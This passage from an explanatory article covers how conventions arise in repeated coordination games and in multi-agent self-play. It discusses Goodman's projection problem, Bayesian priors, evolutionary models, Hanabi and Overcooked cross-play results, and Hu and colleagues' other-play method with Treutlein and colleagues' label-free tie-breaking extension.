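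The players must still have the same goal when choosing a rule. With seven options, choosing between the two tried options after a miss gives the shortest average, 2 5/7 rounds, but the players could keep missing indefinitely. Choosing among the untried options instead takes three rounds on average and never more than four. Suppose Ann wants the shortest average and Ben wants a guarantee, and each follows the only optimal rule for their goal. If they miss in the first round, they are certain to miss in the second, because Ann will choose a tried option and Ben an untried one.

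### Goodman's problem

Goyal and Janssen argue that rationality does not entitle Ann to expect Ben at St Pancras in the eleventh week, even if they have met there for the previous ten.

When two strangers play a game repeatedly, simple models of learning assume that each expects the other to keep behaving as before, or at least to follow a fixed pattern. Ann knows that Ben's behaviour is not fixed, because he is learning about her while she learns about him. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proposed a more sophisticated kind of learning that allows for this, but it does not ensure that players ever coordinate. Ann could go to Marylebone every week and Ben to St Pancras, each expecting the other to see the problem and switch next time. Their failures to meet would not prove either expectation unreasonable.

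Once the players have matched, their past choices fit many patterns. Ten weekly meetings at St Pancras are consistent with a plan to go there forever, a plan to change stations after ten weeks, and infinitely many others. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Goyal and Janssen use the term "projection problem" for the question of which pattern to extend. Goodman had argued that any finite set of observations supports conflicting predictions, depending on the terms used to describe them.

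This example adapts Goodman's best-known one. Ann calls the two options Top and Bottom, and Ben calls them Tottom and Bop. Up to and including a certain date, Tottom means Ann's Top and Bop means her Bottom. After that date, the meanings are swapped. On that date both choose Top, which Ben calls Tottom, and they match for the first time. Each decides to stick to the same option. Ann then chooses Top again and Ben chooses Tottom again, but Tottom now means Bottom, so they fail to match, and each can accuse the other of having changed.

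Ben's words are no odder than the other player's. Their meaning depends on the date when they are translated into the other player's language, but Top also depends on the date when translated into Ben's, since it means Tottom before the date and Bop after it. Knowing both languages would not help the players, because they would still have to choose which one to use.

Nobody speaks like Ben, and people who share a language are unlikely to fail for this reason. But they can fail in a similar way if they classify the same events differently. For example, a couple who ate at Luigi's last Friday may both mean to carry on as before, but they will do different things if one thinks of Luigi's as their usual place and the other thinks they take turns.

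### Bayesian learning and prior beliefs

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under a condition on their prior beliefs, rational players in a repeated game eventually predict each other accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player's prior beliefs assign probabilities to the strategies that the other might follow throughout the game. She plays a best reply to these beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Because a strategy covers the whole game, it can include how the other player learns.

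The condition is easiest to understand in a strong form called the grain of truth, which requires each player to give the other's actual strategy a probability above zero. Goyal and Janssen show what can happen without it, using an example roughly like this one. Suppose Ben will go to St Pancras every week, but Ann is certain that he will eventually switch to Marylebone and stay there. She thinks he will start at Marylebone with probability 2/3, switch after one week with probability 2/9, switch after two weeks with probability 2/27, and so on.

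Each week Ben goes to St Pancras, and Ann rules out one more of these possibilities. She raises the probabilities of the others in proportion, and because of the pattern in her prior, the probability that he will move in the coming week is again 2/3. She therefore goes to Marylebone every week and never meets him. She applies Bayes' rule correctly and always makes the best reply given her beliefs.

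Now suppose she assigns a probability of one in a thousand to Ben always going to St Pancras, and reduces her other probabilities in proportion. After six weeks, that probability has risen to about 42%. She now thinks it more likely than not that he will be at St Pancras in the seventh week, so she joins him there.

Ann therefore needs to give only a tiny probability to the right strategy, but she has no way of knowing which one that is. An endless game has uncountably many strategies, so no list, even an infinite one, could include them all. A prior can give a positive probability only to as many strategies as would fit on a list, and Goyal and Janssen point out that nearly all strategies must therefore get zero. If priors are merely subjective, there is little reason to expect Ann's to give any probability to the strategy Ben is following.

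Goyal and Janssen argue that even if sensible players avoid bizarre strategies, Ann can concentrate on the ordinary ones only if she and Ben agree on which strategies are ordinary and each knows that the other agrees. This agreement amounts to a convention about what past behaviour indicates, and Kalai and Lehrer's condition presupposes it.

The theorem itself uses a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which roughly requires that players not rule out anything that has positive probability under the strategies they actually follow. Goyal and Janssen argue that this does not help in the cases that interest them. If Ann and Ben toss coins until they match and then repeat, each possible sequence of play has positive probability, so their priors must give positive probability to those particular sequences out of uncountably many. Later work by Lehrer and others weakens the condition further,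 but players then learn to predict only the near future. Goyal and Janssen take this to mean that the convention may be vaguer than they first suggested, but that players still need one.

Even players with suitable priors may not settle on one option. Alternating between the stations for ever is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and so is tossing a coin every week. Ann and Ben could learn to predict each other's strategies perfectly, each expecting the other to toss a coin, and still miss each other half the time.

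Goyal and Janssen conclude that a theory of conventions must start from some existing coordination, not only from rational individuals, and use that coordination to explain how more arises.

### Whether people find the optimal rule

Even when a uniquely optimal rule exists, players still have to discover it. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, Blume and Gneezy (2000) tested whether people do. They found evidence of optimal learning only when they limited both the difficulty of the task and the information participants received. Irrelevant information and greater complexity each hindered learning, and participants did not reliably use the optimal strategy even when it was unique.

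Options arranged on a circle show how demanding such a rule can be. Suppose Ann and Ben each see a disc with five identical sectors, which may be rotated or flipped differently for each of them. In the first round they pick different sectors, and both see which two. Exactly one remaining sector is equally far from both picks. It is the sector opposite them if they are adjacent, and the single sector between them if they are not. The best rule is for both to choose this sector in the second round, which guarantees a match. If the five options had no circular order, they could need a third round.

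Blume and Gneezy later gave people essentially this second-round problem in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (2010). The disc had two black sectors and three white ones, and participants earned money if two choices fell on the same sector. The researchers randomly rotated and flipped the disc each time, so nobody could use a rule such as "the sector at the top". The black sectors were adjacent in some sessions and separated in others. One white sector was always distinct from the other two, but participants had to consider both the colours and their order around the disc to see this.

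Someone who notices only the colours will prefer black, because two people choosing at random between the two black sectors match half the time, compared with a third of the time for the three white ones. As with the knot in the block, someone who notices the distinct sector does better by choosing it only if the partner is likely enough to have noticed it too. That probability must be above one-third if everyone who has noticed the sector chooses it and everyone else picks a black one at random.

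Blume and Gneezy had people play both with a partner and alone, to separate failure to see the distinct sector from doubts about the partner. A participant playing alone chose twice, from two differently rotated discs, and won if she picked the same sector both times, without having to consider what anyone else had noticed. Some participants failed even then, so they had evidently not found the rule. Participants also chose differently with a partner than alone, which suggests that some saw the distinct sector but doubted that their partner would. The distinct sector was easier to spot when the black sectors were separated.

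In another part of the experiment, players could choose an alternative to the disc game. The alternative paid at least as much as two people could expect from choosing black, so playing the disc game made sense only if they hoped to match on the distinct sector. People whose partner had chosen the disc game for them were more likely to pick the distinct sector than people who had simply been given the game. They seem to have taken their partner's decision as a sign that the partner had seen the solution.

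### How a slight conflict of interest can help

Bhaskar finds a way to break the tie between repeating and alternating in games where the players do not want exactly the same thing. In the battle of the sexes, for example, Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 1 if they meet at Luigi's, and the reverse at Fabio's. They play the game twice. Because the players and their positions are otherwise identical, they must start with the same strategy, so in the first round each goes to their own favourite with the same probability.

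If their rule is to repeat after a match, whoever gets their favourite restaurant in the first round also gets it in the second. Ann gets 4 in total if they first meet at Luigi's and only 2 if they first meet at Fabio's, so both players hold out for their favourite. In equilibrium each goes there with probability 5/7, and they meet in the first round only about 41% of the time. If their rule is to alternate, each gets 3 in total wherever they first meet. Neither cares which restaurant comes first, so each picks either one with probability one half, and they meet in the first round half the time.

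Over both rounds, each player can expect about 1.83 with the alternating rule and 1.62 with the repeating rule. The two rules are no longer equally good, and both players have the same reason to prefer alternating. Bhaskar calls the alternating rule egalitarian and the repeating rule bourgeois, and proves that the egalitarian rule is better in the two-round game however small the conflict of interest.

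The advantage can be very small, though. If the favourite restaurant is worth 1.1 instead of 2, the alternating rule gains each player only about 0.003 over the two rounds. Slight differences in pay made it harder for people to use labels in the experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, but Bhaskar expects them to make it easier for perfectly rational players to find a rule. He has to assume that players will adopt a symmetric plan whenever it is better for both than every other, which is Gauthier's principle of coordination applied to plans for the whole game. He offers no evidence that people notice such differences, or would trust a partner to act on them.

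The result also depends on how long the game lasts and how much the players care about the future. In a four-round game with equal weight on every round, a couple who first meet at Luigi's can balance their payoffs by going there twice and then to Fabio's twice, or by alternating. Both plans remove the conflict completely, so the players again have no basis for choosing between them. If they discount later rounds, two plans are rarely exactly equal, so there is nearly always a single best one. In an endless game, Bhaskar finds a unique best plan only if a payoff in the next round is worth at most half as much as the same payoff now. More patient players can balance their payoffs perfectly in infinitely many ways.

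### How populations settle on a convention

Evolutionary models explain how conventions can arise among people who do not reason about each other's reasoning. *Conventions revisited* starts from Lewis's suggestion that conventions might come from people following simple, adaptive rules, and connects it to two models published in 1993.

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models a large population from which players are drawn at random to meet in each period. Each player hears what a sample of earlier players did and, apart from occasional mistakes, makes the best reply to it. Suppose newcomers to a new town have to decide which side of the road to drive on, and each hears about three recent drivers and does what most of them did. If the first few drivers happen to keep left, newcomers are more likely to hear about drivers on the left and to keep left themselves. Their choices add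 to the evidence that later newcomers hear, so a pattern that began by chance becomes hard to reverse.

Bokrantz explains in an essay on Young's model that if players never make mistakes, any equilibrium in which nobody randomises could become the convention. Once everyone keeps left, every sample of past play shows people keeping left, and nobody has a reason to change. Mistakes can move a population from one convention to another, and some conventions are easier to leave than others.

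Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, also study a finite population with continuing mistakes, which they call mutations. They show that mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that can last in the long run. In a population of 100 people playing Hi-Lo, with payoffs of 2 for High and 1 for Low, High is the best reply once more than a third of the others choose it. About 34 simultaneous mistakes would move the population from Low to High, but moving it back would take about 67. If mistakes are rare, the population will therefore spend nearly all its time at High.

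Mistakes do not favour either side of the road, because switching the town from left to right takes as many of them as switching it back. Over an immensely long period, the town would spend half its time with each convention, but in the meantime it would keep whichever it had. If 100 drivers each independently make a mistake 1% of the time, the chance that more than half do so at once is below one in 10⁷⁰.

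Separate towns can therefore settle on different conventions even if their inhabitants are exactly alike. If each of ten isolated towns is equally likely to end up driving on the left or the right, the chance that all ten agree is only 1 in 512. A driver who has learned perfectly from everything that happened in a town that keeps left will still meet oncoming traffic if he drives the same way in a town that keeps right.

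The inhabitants of these towns escape Goyal and Janssen's objection only because the models assume that people use the past as a guide and classify it the same way. Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioral Economics* describe labels in evolutionary models as the language in which players encode their experience and recognise that a new situation is like an old one. A newcomer who has seen only northbound cars, all keeping left along a riverbank, might learn the rule "keep to the river side". That rule fits everything he has seen but will put him in the path of northbound traffic when he drives south.

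## Conventions that agents build in self-play

In self-play, an artificial agent learns by playing a game many times with copies of itself or with partners that train alongside it. It tries actions, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. If the game has several equally good conventions, the agents in one training run tend to settle on one of them. Agents trained in a separate, isolated run of the same program may settle on a different one.

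### How a small difference grows

Suppose Ann trains a pair of agents on the train game. After each round of training, each agent multiplies its probability of choosing a station by how often that choice succeeds, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training a neural network is more complicated, but the feedback is similar. Suppose also that both agents happen to start with a 51% chance of choosing St Pancras. An agent that goes there meets its partner 51% of the time, and an agent that goes to Marylebone meets its partner 49% of the time. The new probability of choosing St Pancras is

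(0.51 × 0.51) / (0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.49) ≈ 0.52.

Choosing St Pancras now succeeds slightly more often, so the next round strengthens the preference further. The probability rises to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78% and 93%, and passes 99% in the seventh round.

If Ben trains another pair that happens to start at 49%, his agents will settle on Marylebone just as quickly. Both pairs then score perfectly in training, but if an agent from Ann's pair is matched with one from Ben's, the two will never meet.

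More training does not help, because once self-play has found an equilibrium in a cooperative game, neither player has an incentive to explore other equilibria alone. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a small grid on which two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward when they occupy different green squares. In one run the red agent might learn to go up and the blue one down, and in another run the reverse. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right, but robots from separate runs would crash half the time.

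### Why self-play works in chess

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. In these games one side wins what the other loses, and it does not matter if separate runs find different equilibria. Let v(a, b) be the amount the first player wins when the players use strategies a and b. Suppose one run finds the equilibrium (a, b) and another finds (a′, b′). In an equilibrium, the first player cannot raise v by changing strategy alone, and the second cannot lower it. Therefore

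v(a, b) ≤ v(a, b′) ≤ v(a′, b′) ≤ v(a′, b) ≤ v(a, b).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all four values are equal. A player from one run can therefore face an opponent from the other and do just as well as before. The argument fails in the train game because the second player wants to raise the payoff, not lower it.

The other player's mistakes can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give a simple example of each. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 because the human plays badly. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to help it reach a reward of 8, but the human makes a different move and both get 1. A partner from another training run may do the same damage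 without making a mistake, because it follows a different convention.

### Hanabi and the cross-play test

Researchers often study this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5. Players try to build a stack of each colour in ascending order, and score a point for every card they add, up to 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight hint tokens to tell another player which of their cards have a particular colour or number. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when none are left.

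Because hints are scarce, agents do better when their hints convey more than their literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable. The five colours can be renamed in 120 ways without changing the game, so a convention that gives one colour a special meaning has equally good alternatives.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested whether agents that had learned such conventions could play with each other in a cross-play test, which pairs agents from separate training runs. They trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method for Hanabi, using four versions of the neural network and three random seeds for each. A seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the network's initial settings. Every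 pair of agents then played 10,000 games.

With their training partners, the SAD agents scored 23.97 out of 25 on average. With the other SAD agents they scored 2.52.

Agents trained separately can interpret the same hint differently. One SAD agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but another read it as "play your second card". If the partner plays that card and it does not fit, the team loses a life. Neither agent has made a mistake by the standards of its own training, where its interpretation of the hint had worked.

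### What a low cross-play score can mean

Agents can fail with partners they did not train with even in games where no conventions are tied, so the gap between 23.97 and 2.52 does not by itself measure how much damage ties cause.

The runs may settle on conventions of unequal value. Suppose agents learn Hi-Lo, with payoffs of 2 for High and 1 for Low, using the rule from the train example but multiplying by the average payoff. If both start with less than a one-third chance of choosing High, they end up choosing Low every time. An agent from this run will fail to coordinate with one from a run that settled on High, even though the payoffs favour High. A better learning method could fix this by finding the best convention in every run, whereas in a pure tie both runs have already found a best convention.

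Agents can also fail with new partners because they never learned to respond to moves that their training partner didn't make. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to guess the animal. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and the number is always even for one animal and odd for the other. Bob can therefore work out the answer whichever button Alice presses, so the players do not need to agree on a convention. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned what to do only for the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

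### How much of the Hanabi gap comes from ties

Hu and colleagues also trained twelve agents with an auxiliary task. While learning to play, these agents had to predict whether each card was playable, safe to discard, or neither as far as they could tell. They did slightly better than the plain SAD agents with their own partners and far better with strangers:

| | With training partners | With separately trained agents |
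|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with the auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |

The task removed about 70% of the gap, even though it treats all colours alike and so cannot help separate runs agree on which colour should carry a special meaning. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal. If so, most of the original failure was avoidable. The plain SAD agents may well have adopted interchangeable conventions that clashed, but they could have scored just as well in training with conventions that unfamiliar partners would mostly have understood.

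A self-play agent from earlier work scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A different seed can make an agent prefer blue to red, so clashing colour conventions could have ruined these games. But Hu and colleagues had picked this agent for its cross-play score, so it shows what self-play can achieve rather than what it usually does. In the main experiment, each SAD agent failed with all the others, including the two that used the same version of the network and differed only in their seed.

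Hu and colleagues also trained two populations of four agents each, in which every agent practised with the others in its population. Agents scored about 23.5 with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The populations used colour hints in very different ways, so a tie between conventions remained, but it did little harm because the agents seldom gave them.

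A further attempt used level-k reasoning, starting from an agent that played at random. Since a random player's hints follow no convention, Hu and colleagues hoped that later agents would learn to take hints at face value. Progress was slow and uneven. At the ninth level the agents scored 10.26 with partners from their own run and 6.87 with partners from other runs, and both scores were lower at the tenth. The researchers say they should have expected this, because the method has no way of choosing between equally good options. Their other-play method, which pairs an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, raised cross-play scores further.

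### Overcooked and unfamiliar kitchens

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way, and the researchers designed five kitchens to make this difficult.

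The researchers recorded people playing together and trained models to imitate them. They then paired self-play agents with one of these models, which stood in for a human partner. The agents did far worse than they had with themselves. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the simulated human was a weaker player. But an agent that had trained with the same simulated human did much better with it than the self-play agents did, so the simulated human's weakness could not explain the whole drop.

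Agents that had trained with a separate imitation model also outperformed the self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern, though weaker, when they repeated the comparison with real people. They attribute the advantage mainly to the ability of agents trained with human models to adapt to a partner's actions. In one example, a person stands near both the onions and the dishes. The best plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the agent fetches a dish, but the person heads for the dishes. A self-play agent that expects its partner to follow the best plan also goes for a dish, and nobody fetches the onion.

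Gessler and colleagues later asked whether failures in these kitchens came from conventions or from fragility. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play for each kitchen. They then trained ten more, but started their practice games from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together. The agents still practised only with themselves, so they had no chance to agree on a convention with the others. In two of the five kitchens, even the ordinary agents did about as well with strangers as with themselves. The average scores in the other three were:

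| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: strangers | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents failed mostly because they had not seen enough of the game, and that the original *Overcooked* is a poor test of coordination with strangers. The figures support this well for the Forced Coordination kitchen. In the other two kitchens, strangers still scored well below training partners, though no pairing still failed completely.

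The researchers suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, so a tie may have contributed to the failures there. But the cooks can see each other and have many moves in which to adjust. An agent that has learned to respond to either strategy can follow its partner's lead, while one that has practised only its own strategy may get stuck. So many failures that begin with a tie are also failures to adapt, unlike failures in the one-shot train game, where players have no chance to adjust.

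To make conventions matter more, Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. In some of them, that cook can press a button to show the other the recipe. Pressing it loses points, but a stranger would understand it. Self-play agents usually avoid the penalty by inventing a private signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the counter between them. In the simplest of these kitchens, they averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with strangers, some of whom stopped working or kept serving the wrong dish. Training the agents from varied starting situations raised the score with strangers only to −17.

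Another method, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with many self-play agents taken from different stages of their training. It reduced the gap to about 20 points, but its agents scored only 64 with their own partners and 46 with strangers, so a small gap can mean that agents play equally badly with everyone.

### Play with strangers in 2025 and 2026

Self-play can do much better when the training is more varied. Jha and colleagues kept a single training partner but constantly changed the task, using a generator that could produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. On their small grid with two green squares, they randomized the positions of the squares and the players' starting points, but excluded the arrangement used for the test. In that arrangement, agents from separate runs earned 93.1% of the maximum reward. A player who always responded perfectly to its partner would have earned 95.5%,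 because reaching the squares takes a few steps. The two conventions were still equally good, but agents trained this way could coordinate without having learned the same one.

The method also worked in *Overcooked*, where 80 people played with the agents in two of the original kitchens. The agents had never seen these kitchens, yet they scored higher with people than agents trained there by fictitious co-play. They scored lower than agents from E3T, a form of self-play that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict that partner's moves. People nevertheless rated the agents trained on many kitchens as more cooperative, and bumped into them less often. Given what Gessler and colleagues found, some of the improvement probably comes from experiencing more situations rather than from choosing conventions better.

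Programs that play Hanabi usually encode the cards and hints as a long string of zeros and ones. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) instead described the game to their agent in words and had it choose among actions also described in words. They trained it by ordinary self-play. With this change, agents from separate runs scored about as well together in the two-player game as they did with their training partners, which the researchers describe as a first for Hanabi agents that learn through self-play.

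Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that the text makes it easier to treat colours alike, because two situations that differ only in colour have nearly identical descriptions. The agents in different runs may also have started with similar leanings, since they read the text with a small language model already trained on other writing. The comparison used only three runs of each method. The new agents scored less consistently when they played with agents trained by other methods, though they still adapted better than most of the alternatives.

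Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, created a standard test of whether agents can play Hanabi with humanlike partners. They trained these partners on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online community whose members share a set of written conventions. The partners first learned to imitate the human players, then improved through self-play while staying close to human style. Their average scores with various agents in the two-player game were:

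| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Humanlike partners with each other** | 22.76 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 21.04 |
| **Agent trained with an imitation of human play** | 19.41 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 14.01 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | 10.16 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described** | 9.91 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.43 |

The agent trained with off-belief learning did best of those tested, although it used no human games. This method trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if they came from a fixed strategy different from its own, which stops it from reading private meanings into them. So an agent can do well with people who follow many conventions without learning those conventions. The third-place agent was trained on only 1,858 human games, and a version trained on the full collection scored 22.59.

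DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. Describing the human conventions to it nearly doubled its score, but it still scored zero in at least half of its games. It did relatively better with three players, averaging over 14 and slightly outscoring the other agents the researchers tested, though none of those was trained by off-belief learning. It played only 100 games in each condition, and newer models may do much better. The humanlike partners also imitate players from a single community, and Dizdarević and colleagues say they still need to test these partners with real people.

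People find unfamiliar partners difficult too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which Hanabi players with more than 500 hours of experience played with a range of strangers. Two AI agents did better than these experts at the same task, although the experts clearly outperformed the agents when paired with other experts. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together after each game.

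Some language models from 2026 also have trouble anticipating people. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, mostly smaller and cheaper versions, in a game where a pedestrian and a driver reach a crossing at the same time. Both players want to cross first, so their interests partly conflict, but both lose heavily if they collide. The researchers replaced one player in recorded human games with a language model and estimated what would have happened. Four models made collisions more likely than human players did. The fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, made them less likely but was also less likely to cross first.

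Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions before acting did not significantly improve safety. Describing patterns from successful human games helped more. These patterns included making it clear early who will go first and yielding to the player better placed to cross. With this description, three of the models that had been riskier than people became safer than people, while still crossing first about as often.

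## Other-play and the label-free coordination problem

Agents from separate self-play runs fail to coordinate because each run settles ties between equally good conventions by chance. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in 2020 to train agents that avoid this problem, and introduced it with a game of ten levers. Two strangers, Ann and Ben, each pull one lever without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they each get a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. They share no labels for the levers, so Ann can't pick "the third from the left" and expect Ben to find the same one.

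The levers pose the same choice as Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's $12 and $5 objects. Players who both aim for a payoff of 1 match one time in nine and expect about 0.11 each, while players who both pull the odd lever are sure to get 0.9 each. If all ten levers had a payoff of 1, players could expect only 0.1 each, so lowering one lever's payoff lets both players earn far more. But self-play would never settle on that lever, because two agents that train together can earn more by coordinating on any of the other nine.

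The same reasoning works for any set of levers. Suppose group j contains nⱼ interchangeable levers that pay rⱼ each. Ann chooses from group j with probability aⱼ and Ben with probability bⱼ, and each picks evenly within the group. Their expected payoff is

a₁b₁(r₁/n₁) + a₂b₂(r₂/n₂) + …

The products aⱼbⱼ add up to 1 at most, so the total cannot exceed the largest r/n. The players reach that maximum if both always choose from the group with the largest r/n. With m levers paying 1 and a single lever paying x, they should therefore pull the single lever whenever

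x > 1/m.

In the lever game, the odd lever is the better choice if it pays more than 1/9, so even a payoff of 0.12 would be enough. But if two levers pay 1 and one pays 0.5, choosing randomly between the first two and choosing the third both have an expected payoff of 0.5. Two players who break this tie differently will never choose the same lever.

### The other-play objective

Hu and colleagues imagine several companies building agents that must interact in situations nobody can foresee, as driverless cars from different firms do. The companies cannot agree on strategies in advance, but they can agree on a learning method, and Hu and colleagues ask which one they should choose.

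Let π¹ and π² be the policies of the two players, and let J(π¹, π²) be the total reward they can expect together. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest value of

J_OP = E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, and it may relabel states and observations as well as actions. The policy φ(π²) is the second player's policy after this relabelling. If π² always pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π²) always pulls lever 7. E is the average over all symmetries, weighted equally.

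In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways of rearranging the nine levers that pay 1. None of them moves the 0.9 lever. If both policies pull lever 3, they match only under the one in nine symmetries that leave lever 3 in place, so J_OP is 1/9. If both policies pull the 0.9 lever, they always match, so J_OP is 0.9.

The formula relabels only the second player because relabelling both players in the same way would change nothing. Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling each player separately at random would give the same result, and this roughly describes two designers with no shared labels.

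They also argue that if Ben's designer uses other-play, Ann's designer can do no better than to use it too. But if Ben's agent comes from an unknown self-play run, an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever will never match it. Ann's agent would then do better to pull any of the other nine levers, which gives it a one-in-nine chance of earning 1.

### Training with relabelled partners

A designer can add other-play to almost any self-play method by changing what the agents see. Each practice game has four steps:

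1. The program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately.
2. Each agent observes the game through its own relabelling, and the program translates its actions back into the original game.
3. Both agents receive the reward from the original game.
4. The learning method makes successful actions more likely, and the next game starts with new symmetries.

Hu and colleagues applied other-play to Hanabi using the 120 ways of exchanging its five colours. Suppose one agent starts to hint "red" to mean "play your newest card". Its partner sees the colours under different names, and the two agree on which colour is red in only one game out of five on average, so the private signal seldom works. A hint about a card's number still works, because exchanging the colours doesn't change the numbers.

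Other-play worked as intended in the lever game. Across 30 runs, its agents earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers, while self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed with strangers.

In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. The auxiliary task of predicting which cards were playable helped more, raising the score to 17.65. When Hu and colleagues combined the two, the score rose to 22.07. Agents scored about 24 with their training partners in every condition, so other-play hardly reduced those scores.

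Agents with the simplest networks played almost perfectly with each other, while those with larger networks developed different strategies. One agent trained by other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so swapping the colours doesn't disrupt it, but a partner from another training run won't necessarily have learned it.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and without knowing how either worked. Different people played the same deck with the two agents, so that neither agent benefited from easier cards. The results were:

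| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score with people** | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| **Games in which the team lost all its lives** | 45% | 85% |

The other-play agent scored higher than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. If neither agent had an advantage, a result at least this favourable to other-play would occur about four times in a thousand. However, the agents may also have differed in other ways, because Hu and colleagues took the self-play agent from an earlier project and trained the other-play agent themselves. They describe the results as preliminary.

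### The label-free coordination game

Hu and colleagues argued informally that other-play was the best method for designers without shared labels. Treutlein and colleagues formalised the problem in 2021 and found that the argument tacitly assumed that only one policy maximises the other-play objective.

The players in the label-free coordination game are the designers of the agents. Each designer receives a copy of the same underlying game with randomly changed labels, uses a learning method to train a full team on that copy, and keeps only the agent for their own position. These agents then play the original game together, with each agent's policy translated from its copy's labels to the original ones. The designers share the agents' reward. The label-free coordination problem is to find one learning method to recommend to all the designers.

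Treutlein and colleagues also extended other-play so that a relabelling can swap the players as well as their options, much as a structural rule treats interchangeable players alike.

Their main example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they do not. After the first round, each sees what the other did. If they matched, one policy has both repeat their choice and another has both switch. This is the tie between repeating and alternating that Goyal and Janssen had described in 1996.

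The first round is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. In the second round, players who missed before expect 0 again, and what happens to the others depends on whether their policies agree:

| | Second round after a match | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| **Both repeat or both switch** | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |
| **One repeats and the other switches** | −1 | ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5 |

Both "repeat" and "switch" are optimal under other-play. Other-play stops agents from relying on the names of the levers, but each relabelling lasts for the whole game, so both policies can still use the history of play.

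In 320 training runs, 51% of the policies were of one type and 49% of the other. When Treutlein and colleagues paired agents from different runs, the average score was −0.03, about what the agents would have earned by guessing in both rounds. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' plain other-play agents had also scored over 8 points lower with strangers than with training partners. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between equally good policies might explain this gap better than poor optimisation does.

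### A tie-breaking rule made from a random network

Treutlein and colleagues repaired other-play by adding a tie-breaking rule that all designers share. Each designer trains several policies by other-play, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The score only needs to rank the tied policies in the same order for every designer, and it doesn't measure how well they play.

An untrained neural network with random weights turns the record of each game into a number, and a policy's score is the average of these numbers over 2,048 games. Anyone who starts from the same random seed gets the same network.

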